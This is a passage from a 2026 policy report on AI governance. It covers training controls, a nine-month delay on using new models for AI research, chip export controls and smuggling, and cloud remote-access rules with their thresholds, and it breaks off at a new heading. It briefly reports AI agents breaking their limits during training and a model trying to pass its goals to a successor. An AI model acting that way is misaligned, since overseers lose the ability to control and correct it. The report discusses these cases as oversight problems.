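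In reinforcement learning, a model already acts during training, and OpenAI's agents first broke their limits at that stage. A test between training and internal use would have come too late to stop them. To address this danger, a regulator would have to examine a model during the training run and be able to interrupt it, which is a control on training.

Testing a model does not prevent theft, so developers need to protect its weights as soon as they exist. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for AI developers. The first should stop amateur hackers, and the fifth should stop the world's best attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as "aligned with" the second level. Delaney and Acharya thought in 2025 that no single company could afford the fifth level, and that measures such as completely isolated networks might slow research. They wanted the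 government to help by sharing intelligence about attackers and testing companies' defences.

Weight security lets a company develop any model it can protect from theft. The third function of a halt is to leave rivals nothing to steal, and weight security could serve that purpose better than any release control. But if the law barred companies from training stronger models until they reached the fifth security level, and none could reach it soon, frontier training would stop. A security standard can therefore be a modest precaution or a conditional halt, depending on how high the government sets it and what happens to companies that fall short.

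### A nine-month rule for AI research

The most direct way to address the danger of AI building its own successor is to restrict which models may do AI research. AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models that finished training perhaps at least nine months earlier for this research. Companies could still train and sell newer models.

If Mythos finished training around the time Anthropic began using it, in late February, this rule would have kept it out of Anthropic's research until late November. The public could have used it for most of that time. The group calls this a "negative internal-public gap", because customers would get each model before the company's researchers could use it to build the next one.

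The rule would slow the process in which each model helps to build a better one. Each cycle would take at least nine months, so only two could be completed in two years. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would allow 8 to 12, and Anthropic's voluntary 14 days would allow 52, though the time needed for training would reduce all of these numbers. The rule would make the most difference if AI could improve itself very quickly. People who doubt that it can might accept the rule because they would expect to lose little by it.

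Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research. Asking a new model to repair a program that prepares training data probably counts, but it is less clear whether asking it to summarise a meeting about the program does. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could work this out with practice. It would like exceptions for safety research, testing and monitoring, unless the exceptions made the rule too complicated or companies exploited them.

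A limit on risk, which the group prefers, could respond to what a particular model does. If a company catches a model trying to pass on its goals to its successor, the company should stop using that model, however old it is. Letting a company use a new model internally before release might also help it find out whether the model is safe. AI Futures Project sees some merit in this argument but would rather companies first try a model on work where mistakes matter less than in AI research.

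This rule already limits development, even though it forbids no training run. It directly restricts the use of a stronger model to build its successors, which is the second function of a halt. Under the definitions used here, the rule counts as pacing because it slows the arrival of stronger models without preventing it.

The rule would also create an odd imbalance if only American companies had to obey it. A Chinese developer could use a newly released American model for research at once, while the company that built it had to wait nine months. A thief could do the same with stolen weights. The rule would therefore have to come with good security and some limits on what foreign customers could do with a new model, or else apply to foreign developers too.

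## Controlling the supply of chips and data centres

American rules on testing, release and internal use do not bind developers in other countries. The US government cannot make Chinese companies wait nine months before using a new model for research, but it can try to limit their supply of chips, as it has since 2022. How well this works depends on whether those companies can get chips, or the means to make them, from other suppliers.

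### What makes a chokepoint

A stage of supply is a chokepoint if it meets three conditions. First, so few firms or places provide it that one government, or a small group of governments, can cut off nearly all of it. Second, buyers have no good substitute. Third, a rival would need a long time to build its own. Concentration alone is not enough. If a single company made all the world's server racks, a government could stop it from selling to China, but Chinese metalworkers would probably be making racks within months.

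The strength of a chokepoint is best measured by how long it holds a rival back. A control starts to hurt once any stockpile runs out, and it stops working when the rival finds a substitute, builds its own supply or smuggles in enough to manage. Whether something is a chokepoint also depends on who the rival is. TSMC's factories in Taiwan are a chokepoint for China today, and they would become one for the United States if a war cut the island off.

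China has chokepoints of its own, so it can retaliate against American chip controls in other parts of the AI economy. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, divide that economy into eight layers. They judge that the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, while China dominates critical raw materials and leads in energy. They also put the two sides level in AI models. This is a difficulty for supporters of chip controls, because after four years the controls have not given the United States a lead in models to match its lead in chips.

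### Why governments control chips and not algorithms

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models.

- **Detectable.** Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. CeSIA lists signs that an inspector could look for, including new substations, waste heat, cooling equipment and shipping records.
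- **Excludable.** A chip in one building cannot also be in another, so a government can keep it from somebody. Anyone can copy an algorithm without taking it from its owner.
- **Quantifiable.** A regulator can count chips and multiply by their speed, but has no comparable way to add up ideas.
- **Made by a concentrated supply chain.** A handful of companies dominate several of the hardest steps, and newcomers cannot quickly add capacity.

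Data centres are easier to detect than chips, because a large one can use as much power as a city, while a crate of servers can easily go missing between warehouses. A government can also measure how much compute a company has without learning what the company does with it. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that controls would give people reasons to smuggle chips and build separate supply chains, and both have since happened.

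### The supply chain from China's side

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines is the clearest chokepoint, but ASML is not an American company. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to keep important chipmaking equipment from China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* treats these controls as the first bottleneck for Chinese chips, because they raise the cost of making chips on the scale that frontier AI needs. The controls have not stopped production altogether, as SMIC made a 7-nanometre phone processor without the best machines.

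High-bandwidth memory may now be the tighter limit. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips needs eight stacks of it. *Escape Velocity*, by the analyst firm Futurum, puts the growth in Huawei's chip production at 13.9-fold over nine quarters, and the growth in memory production at the Chinese firm CXMT at 20.6-fold over eleven. That is about 3.2-fold a year for chips and 3.0-fold for memory, so memory is growing slightly more slowly. But Futurum finds that the memory CXMT is shipping in 2026 is equivalent to what SK Hynix, the Korean market leader, shipped in volume in 2024. If so, this chokepoint holds China back by about two years, and by less if CXMT keeps gaining.

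TSMC has a 90 percent share of advanced packaging and dominates fabrication, so a Chinese chip designer has few alternatives outside China. CeSIA cites a 2024 estimate that Nvidia had around 80 percent of the market for training chips. Chinese developers can buy from Huawei instead, but its chips are weaker. In *AI American Dream*, testimony from June 2026, Feith put Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best and thought the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Feith also said that Huawei's latest chip still lagged behind Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Epoch AI found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek all still rely mainly on Nvidia.

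A developer can partly make up for weak chips by using more of them, so China's total output matters more than the quality of each chip. The think tank IFP (2026) estimated that one million of Nvidia's H200 chips would have about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make in 2026, which puts Chinese production at roughly 250,000 H200-equivalents. OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so OpenAI's stock was almost seven times what China could make in all of 2026.

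### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has been expanding its restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, although progress has come "in fits and starts".

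The most ambitious attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule, never took effect in practice. BIS issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled some model weights. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that the rule put countries into tiers. Those in the middle tier could buy leading chips only within caps and after strict checks, and the largest American cloud companies would have had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. One purpose was to concentrate the training of large frontier models in the United States and trusted partner countries, but the rule set no limit on how powerful an American model could be.

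Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The promised replacement did not arrive for another 18 months, leaving exporters unsure which parts of the old guidance still applied.

Then the government loosened controls on China itself. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s there, and in January BIS began to consider licences case by case for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The government would take a 25 percent fee. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calculated that China could acquire the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s on these terms, or 2.3 million if the administration approved every type of chip the rule newly allowed. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* concluded that the maximum sales would put China's total processing power over 250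 percent above its projected level for 2026. With 280,000 H200s, less than a third of CNAS's lower figure, DeepSeek would have matched xAI's Colossus 2 as it stood in March.

These are upper limits, and actual sales may have been much lower. They still show that a president can multiply China's supply of AI chips several times over with one licensing decision, without easing the shortages of machines, memory and factories that limit production there.

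Congress, meanwhile, was moving towards tighter controls. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* notes that interest in restricting remote access to chips grew in the same month that the H200 licences became available, and finds that the two sent mixed signals about American aims. In March 2026, members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking technology in exported chips.

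The policy tightened again on 19 November, when a new rule took effect. Commerce said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule extends licensing to advanced chips bound for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand), where the government sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The rule also restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres and formally abolishes most of the Diffusion Rule.

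The controls also require a chip factory outside China to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the designer or someone else can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. That makes it harder for a Chinese company to design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory produce it.

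### How many chips get through

Most smuggled chips seem to travel through a third country. A company in Malaysia, for example, buys servers it can legally own, then sends them to China. American officials can check the first buyer much more easily than the second.

Criminal cases give some idea of the scale of chip smuggling. The newsletter AI Central counts three smuggling prosecutions in March 2026. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* discusses a Justice Department case over AI chip shipments worth $2.5 billion. At around $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy about 50,000 chips. Prosecutors find only some of the smuggling, so the total must be larger.

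In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China despite the restrictions. A chip needs around 1,000 watts, or perhaps 2,000 including its share of the server, network and cooling, so this might be 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. Much of the evidence comes from private sources at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry.

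Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. Chinese customs record server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping to China. Taiwan records where it sends goods, while China records where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. This gap doesn't prove smuggling, because trade statistics never match exactly and the same category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the machines arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for an ordinary server.

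Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At those prices, $11 billion buys 24,000 to 31,000 servers, or about 200,000 to 250,000 chips if each server holds eight. Smuggling may have added about as much computing power in 2026 as China's own factories, and more if the chips were newer than the H200. Some of the servers may have been legal, but the figure excludes other routes. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is re-export from the United States.

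On 23 November, the US Commerce Department filed a rule adding seven companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The seven include Megaspeed, based in Singapore, and related firms in Malaysia and Thailand (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). American companies now need a licence to sell them technology, and officials will refuse applications by default (Bonifacic, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, 2026). Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not find that they had diverted any.

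A listing is slow to arrive and restricts only the companies it names. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which reviews American technology controls as of December 2026, reports suggested that Commerce had stalled this listing for months despite pressure from the Treasury Secretary. By the time a company is listed, the chips may already be gone, and a smuggler can set up a new company. A licence requirement for a whole country is harder to evade, but it burdens every honest buyer there.

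The November measures affected sellers immediately. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. When so few firms sell AI servers, deterring them can do more than pursuing smugglers. However, the reports cover only the first weeks, too short a time for smugglers to find new routes.

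### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

*Recursive Self-Denial* compares two policies that the United States might follow until 2030. Under a transactional policy, Trump lets Chinese companies keep renting American AI chips but directs the business through the largest American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the administration and Congress restrict remote access, suppress smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium Group models each policy under a weak and an optimistic forecast for Chinese chip production. The lead in the table is the computing power installed in the United States divided by all computing power available to Chinese firms.

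| Policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030, weak Chinese production | US lead in 2030, optimistic Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement | 12× | 17× | 5× |

Strict enforcement doubles the lead by 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. After that, the result depends mainly on how many chips China can make. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because officials fear Chinese retaliation and the advisers closest to the president keep changing.

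These ratios can be turned into a rough estimate of time. Compute for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so a country with a fifth of the compute is about a year behind in the size of model it can train. For a lead of *r* times, the delay in months is

12 × ln *r* / ln 5.

A 17-fold lead comes to about 21 months, a 12-fold lead to 18.5, and a threefold lead to 8. In 2030, strict enforcement would therefore put China further behind than a transactional policy would, by about nine months if Chinese production is weak and about four months if it is strong.

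Even this probably overstates the effect of the controls. By the same formula, a sixfold lead should put the United States 13 months ahead, but the AI Futures Project estimates the current American lead in AI at four to eight months. Chinese developers make up some of the difference by using their compute more efficiently and by learning from American models. A few extra months could matter a great deal in a crisis, but the international halt that Scher and colleagues propose is meant to last for decades if necessary.

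### Whether strict controls speed up Chinese production

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls speed up China's move towards self-reliance. Chinese developers would rather buy from Nvidia. If they can't, they have to buy from Huawei, and that gives Huawei money for research and thousands of engineers who write software for its chips. Selling American chips would keep China dependent on a supply that Washington could later cut off. Nvidia would profit from this policy, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reports on a study that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions.

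IFP replies that Huawei and other Chinese chip companies can't meet the demand they already have. If the shortage is in machines and memory, more orders from Chinese developers don't lead to more chips, so selling American chips adds to China's total and takes little away from Huawei. IFP estimated that approving exports of Nvidia's B30A, a newer chip than the H200, would cut the American advantage in compute to less than fourfold. In the most aggressive scenarios, with similar sales by other American chip companies, China would end up slightly ahead.

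IFP's reply is persuasive for the next year or two. Over a longer period, high prices and guaranteed customers make it worthwhile to build new factories, and Futurum's figures suggest that Chinese memory production is already growing fast. The reply also depends on keeping advanced chipmaking equipment out of China, because banning only the chips while selling the equipment would give Huawei both customers and the means to supply them.

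Selling chips to China probably would not make it give up on self-reliance. AI Central argues that Chinese planners learned from each American reversal that they could not depend on American chips, and that Beijing had already committed its money by the time Washington loosened the rules in January. Rhodium Group likewise says Beijing is trying to do without American chips so that it can build its own industry. Washington has restricted China's supply, restored it and restricted it again, so Beijing has good reason to keep building factories even while it can buy from Nvidia.

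If strict enforcement really did turn weak Chinese production into strong production, and a transactional policy kept it weak, Rhodium Group's figures imply that the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would have given the United States a much larger lead until then, but China would by then have a chip industry that no foreign government could shut off. Someone who thinks the most dangerous years will come before 2030 should therefore favour strict controls, while someone who expects them later has more reason to accept Huang's argument.

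In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) similarly concludes that export controls as a whole can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Wessner would therefore combine narrower restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

### Data centres and electricity

Chips need data centres and electricity to run. American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, around 2 percent of US GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States. Carnegie considers this lead fragile because grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly limit construction there, while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital.

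China, by contrast, has plenty of energy but for now lacks the chips to take full advantage of it. It has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, and TIME quotes an expert who calls energy the input to AI in which the United States is least competitive. Plentiful power lets China run less efficient chips, and would also let it put imported chips to use quickly. Each relaxation of export controls therefore helps China more than it would help a country short of electricity.

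Because a data centre cannot move, local and state governments have powers over it that they lack over software, such as refusing a site, delaying its utility connection or stopping construction. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres in December 2025, and legislators in New York and several other states proposed state pauses in 2026. Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46*, a newsletter's news summary from August 2026, lists a report on lawsuits challenging such moratoria as unconstitutional. Rhodium Group notes a growing backlash against data-centre construction around the November midterm elections, which the Democrats won.

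Unlike an export control, a moratorium on building data centres restricts American developers. A moratorium in one state would mostly send them elsewhere, but a national one would be much harder to avoid. Companies might still build in the Gulf, but the government could use export controls to block chip shipments there. Together, the two measures would limit the growth of computing power for both American and Chinese companies.

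These controls would act slowly, however, because existing data centres would keep running. If OpenAI could use all 1.7 million of its H100-equivalents for one 90-day training run, at half their peak speed, the run would use about 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 13 times the estimate for Grok 4, an increase that would take about 19 months if training compute grew fivefold a year. OpenAI couldn't do this in practice, because its chips are in many places and it needs a large share of them to serve customers. But a company with this much hardware could keep training larger models for some time after construction stopped.

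A moratorium is also a poorly targeted substitute for a limit on dangerous training. It would block a data centre meant only for running existing models, including those that defenders use to find software flaws, while a company with enough chips could still train a stronger model. Many opponents of data centres would accept this, because they object to the noise, the water use or the electricity bills.

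### Who has the chips and what they train

Export controls determine which companies and countries have chips, but they don't limit what the owners train. An American developer training a model in Texas doesn't need an export licence, even if the model is ten times larger than its last one. If strict enforcement achieved Rhodium Group's most favourable scenario, Chinese firms would have one-seventeenth as much computing power as the United States in 2030, but the policy still wouldn't reduce the size of the largest American model. The American lead could grow simply because American companies were building faster.

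Export controls therefore do nothing to prevent the creation of stronger models, the first danger that a halt addresses. They also don't restrict how American companies use those models internally. They help with part of the fifth function, holding rivals back. However, they slow a rival down without making it observe a limit, and they give it little reason to agree to one.

Chip controls may still be a useful complement to limits on American developers. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many advocates of tough controls believe that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too. On the rough conversion above, widening a sixfold lead to a 12-fold one would add about five months, which a government could use for safety. But it would have to order American companies to use the time that way, because they could also use their extra chips to go faster.

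## Controlling access to computing power over the cloud

A government can do very little about an export licence it regrets once the supplier has delivered the chips. A company that rents chips runs its work in someone else's data centre, and the owner can close the company's account in minutes, reopen it the next day, or cut its allowance from 10,000 chips to 500. A government that can direct the owner can therefore correct a mistake about who should have access far more easily when chips are rented than when they are sold.

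Cutting off a developer's cloud access won't take away a trained model if the developer has already downloaded the weights. The developer may also find another provider. Most importantly, someone has to notice that a customer should lose access, and cloud companies have good commercial reasons not to look closely at what their customers are doing.

### Four roles for cloud providers

Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI hardware, and colleagues proposed four roles for cloud companies in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024):

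- **Securing.** The provider protects the models on its machines from thieves.
- **Keeping records.** It knows who rents how much, and can pass this on to the government.
- **Verifying.** It checks whether customers are doing what they say they are doing.
- **Enforcing.** It limits or cuts off customers who break the rules.

Heim and colleagues argued that a cloud provider could do much of the verification without reading a customer's code or data. The provider already knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long, which is enough to estimate the total compute. Other technical signs, such as the traffic between chips, help show whether the work is a large training run.

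Janet Egan and Heim had worked out the record-keeping role in 2023, when they proposed a know-your-customer scheme modelled on the rules that require banks to identify their clients and report suspicious ones. The government would set a compute threshold high enough to exclude ordinary customers and revise it as the technology changed. Providers would check the identity of anyone above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim also wanted other countries to adopt similar rules, since a customer turned away in one country could otherwise rent computing power in another.

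American law has taken up these ideas unevenly, and securing has fared worst. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required large data centre operators to meet security standards in return for general permission to receive chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule also removes the export classification that the Diffusion Rule had created for model weights.

A record-keeping requirement nearly became law in roughly the form its supporters wanted. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that also required identity checks on foreign customers. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back. The January 2026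 rule that made H200 sales to China possible includes a narrower requirement. It requires lists of remote users and know-your-customer checks, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

The November rule requires cloud providers to do some verification and enforcement, but they mainly have to verify who owns the customer, whereas Heim and colleagues were more interested in what the customer was running.

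### The American rule of November 2026

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even to its offices in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters of this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But the bureau's advisory opinions had put computing power supplied over the cloud outside the export rules, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore could not buy H100s without a licence, but it could rent thousands of them from a Malaysian company that had bought them legally.

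The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It regulates the delivery of chips to data centres rather than declaring that renting them out is an export. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or passes it on abroad, needs a licence if they know that the data centre will give access to a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

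"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking. The rule covers both direct and indirect access and requires exporters and data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. This is a kind of know-your-customer rule, but its purpose is to decide who needs a licence, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to give the government a view of frontier development in general.

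The duty to obtain a licence can pass from the seller to the data centre. If a company in Norway buys chips to serve Norwegian customers and rents them to a Chinese developer a year later, the Norwegian company must get a licence for the new use. The duty applies even to an owner who took no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign server does not remove it. American export rules normally ignore a small share of American content in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exception does not apply here.

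Access becomes "significant" above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the export rules' measure of a chip's speed. Operators must add up the computing power they provide across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The Norwegian company would need a licence to rent its Chinese customer 500 H100s in Oslo and 500 in Bergen if the two sites worked as one, but perhaps not if they were separate. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up key issues for the public comments, which the bureau will accept until 19 January 2027.

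Data centres that already provided this much power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those choosing products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because the bureau does not think they pose the same threat. Officials will decide on all other applications case by case, so a Chinese company can still rent a large cluster with their approval.

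The rule also makes assertions, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable", about the legal status of data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access before November. In Wiley's view, American export controls did not bar such access before the new rule. If so, the operators had done nothing wrong and could reasonably object to needing a licence to keep using chips they had received lawfully. Threatening them with future restrictions may partly avoid this objection, because the bureau can restrict new shipments regardless of the legal status of earlier ones.

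The bureau can make a similar threat to governments. If a country tolerates evasion, Washington may restrict imports from it, require licences for chips going there (as the rule already does for five countries) or downgrade its status under the export rules. The United States cannot send inspectors into a foreign data centre at will, so it depends heavily on the owner and the host government wanting more American chips.

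American data centres are easier to inspect, but the rule doesn't cover them. Renting a chip in Texas to a Chinese company is not an export, because the chip stays in the country. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that under both Biden and Trump, the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in the United States.

One argument for letting Chinese developers rent computing power in the United States is that American courts can reach them and their providers could cut them off in a crisis. But Rhodium Group thinks that even its transactional policy, which relies on American cloud companies to serve Chinese customers, would first have to end smuggling and unregulated remote access. Threatening to cut customers off gives little leverage while they can get the same chips without supervision. They can also keep training models until officials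 decide to cut them off.

### How much training fits under the threshold

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800 TPP. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule on sales to China supports this figure. It gives the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100, as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP.

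The number of H100s at the threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.

If these chips average 40 percent of their peak speed, their combined speed is

758 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

At that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, takes about 386 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes ten and a half years. At the 50 percent utilization the European Commission assumes in its examples, the smaller run would still take about ten months.

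Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so only 333 fit under the threshold. Their combined speed is 333 × (2,250 × 10¹²) × 0.4, again 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The training times don't change, because the threshold limits total speed and not the number of chips. This is sensible, because a limit of 758 chips of any kind would have become looser with each new generation.

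The threshold is less strict for developers who train with shorter numbers, because TPP counts an 8-bit operation at half the weight of a 16-bit one. A cluster at the threshold can therefore do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. The table assumes that chips average 40 percent of their peak in both cases, though in practice they may do worse with 8-bit numbers.

| Size of training run | Time with 16-bit numbers | Time with 8-bit numbers |
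|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 39 days | 19 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 386 days | 193 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (estimate for Grok 4) | 53 years | 26 years |

No company would wait 26 years for a model, so if operators obey the rule and officials refuse the licence, a Chinese developer can't use a rented overseas cluster to pretrain one on the scale of Grok 4. This is a real restriction on developers who would otherwise have rented tens of thousands of chips in Malaysia.

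Smaller runs can still produce impressive models. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. On 757 such chips, just under the threshold, that would take about five months. A developer could also fine-tune existing models, run experiments or distil a stronger model. Most of this work takes far less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

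The bureau will also have to revise the threshold if it wants to keep the same capabilities out of reach. If better algorithms continue to cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year, a developer starting in four years could match Grok 4 with 1/81 of its training compute. Training at the threshold would then take about eight months, even with 16-bit numbers. Egan and Heim wanted officials to keep adjusting the threshold, partly for reasons like this.

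The threshold would already be far too high for the international halt that Scher and colleagues propose, because a cluster just below it could exceed their ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks.

By the standards of earlier export policy, however, 12,000,000 TPP is fairly strict. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the Diffusion Rule would have treated shipments of up to 26,900,000 TPP per year to a single recipient as no significant risk to national security. That is about 1,700 H100s. The comparison is loose because the older figure applied to chips a recipient bought in a year, while the new one applies to computing power a data centre provides.

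The threshold is harder to reconcile with the government's policy on sales. CNAS calculated that China could acquire the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s on the terms announced in January, almost 1,200 times the number that a Chinese company can rent abroad without a licence. Each sale needs a licence, so officials could still refuse it. But a government worried about what China trains should be more willing to approve rentals than sales, because it can end a rental.

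A developer might also rent just under 758 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. Pretraining is hard to split this way because the chips have to exchange updates constantly, but reinforcement learning is easier to split. Nine of the data centres could run copies of the model to attempt tasks and send the results to the tenth, which would adjust the weights. The bureau might argue that the developer had linked the sites digitally, but each provider would see only its own part of the work. To detect the whole training run, providers would have to send their records to one place, which a know-your-customer scheme could require.

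### Customers and their headquarters

The rule is meant to keep certain companies from training and running advanced models. It identifies them mostly by where they are headquartered, which is much easier to check than what they are training. Four hypothetical customers of a data centre in Japan show the effect of relying on headquarters.

| Customer | Use | Licence needed under the remote-access rule? |
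|---|---|---|
| Chinese airline renting 1,000 H100s | Answering passengers' questions | Yes |
| Chinese online shop renting 1,000 H100s | Recommending products | No |
| Chinese developer renting 700 H100s | Training a model | No |
| French developer renting 100,000 H100s | Training a frontier model | No |

The airline needs permission even though it trains nothing, because the bureau also wants to restrict the running of advanced models. The online shop is exempt, but it could use its chips for training at night, when fewer people are shopping. Doing so would require a licence, but the data centre would have to notice the change of use. The rule would not apply to the French developer, however dangerous the model it trained.

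This rule is defensible as export policy. The bureau wants to prevent China's military and intelligence services from benefiting from American chips, and Chinese companies may have to cooperate with those services, whatever they rent the chips for. An airline could also pass its access on to a developer. But the rule is a poor substitute for a halt because it restricts customers by who they are rather than by what they use the chips for, whereas a halt would stop the French developer and not affect the airline.

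Headquarters are also easier to disguise or move than a large training run. The rule covers indirect access, so it still applies to a Chinese developer that rents through a reseller in Singapore. But the data centre may deal only with the reseller, which may deal with a shell company whose owners are hard to trace. Five shell companies could each rent 200 chips for the same developer. Banks have struggled with customers like these for decades, despite having much more experience of identity checks. Even a suspected intermediary can stay in business for some time. Megaspeed, which Rhodium Group describes as under investigation for supplying American AI computing power to Chinese customers, was slow to be blacklisted.

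A start-up with Chinese founders could also move to Singapore and cut its ties with any Chinese parent. It would then fall outside the headquarters test, even if the same people kept training the same models. A test based on the size and type of the training run would still apply to it.

Cloud controls don't cover developers that own their chips. If a Chinese company runs its own data centre in Inner Mongolia, there is no cloud provider that the US government could order to cut it off, whether the company bought its chips from Huawei, imported them under licence or had them smuggled in. If renting becomes too difficult, companies that can afford to build data centres will have more reason to do so. Cloud controls therefore depend on chip controls, because cutting off a customer achieves little if it can buy the same chips.

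In the United States, the companies that would do the checking, such as Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, are often developers themselves. Under Heim and colleagues' scheme, such a provider might have to verify a competitor's training run. It could learn when the competitor's next model was coming, or call the run suspicious and delay it by several weeks, which matters when the leading companies are only months apart. A provider that has invested in its customer may instead be tempted to overlook a problem. But Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Claude Fable 5 even though Amazon has a stake in Anthropic, so providers with such ties can evidently still be useful informants.

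The risk of abuse would be smaller if providers only reported chips and hours to a regulator, which would then decide what to do. This would work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips. A government could order their providers to refuse any training run above a certain size, and both companies would have to stop such runs within days. The providers wouldn't need to know where a customer or its parent company was headquartered. But Google and SpaceXAI could continue on their own machines unless the order also covered what providers trained for themselves. An order that did so would be a halt, which the cloud companies would help enforce.

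## How capability spreads without passing a chokepoint

Controls on chips and cloud access depend on the assumption that whoever controls compute controls capability. This is nearly true for building the world's most advanced model, but much less true for matching one that already exists. A developer with few chips can wait for better algorithms, train on a stronger model's answers, or download or steal a finished model. It can also run a weaker model for longer on each problem, or spread a training run over many small sites.

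### Better algorithms

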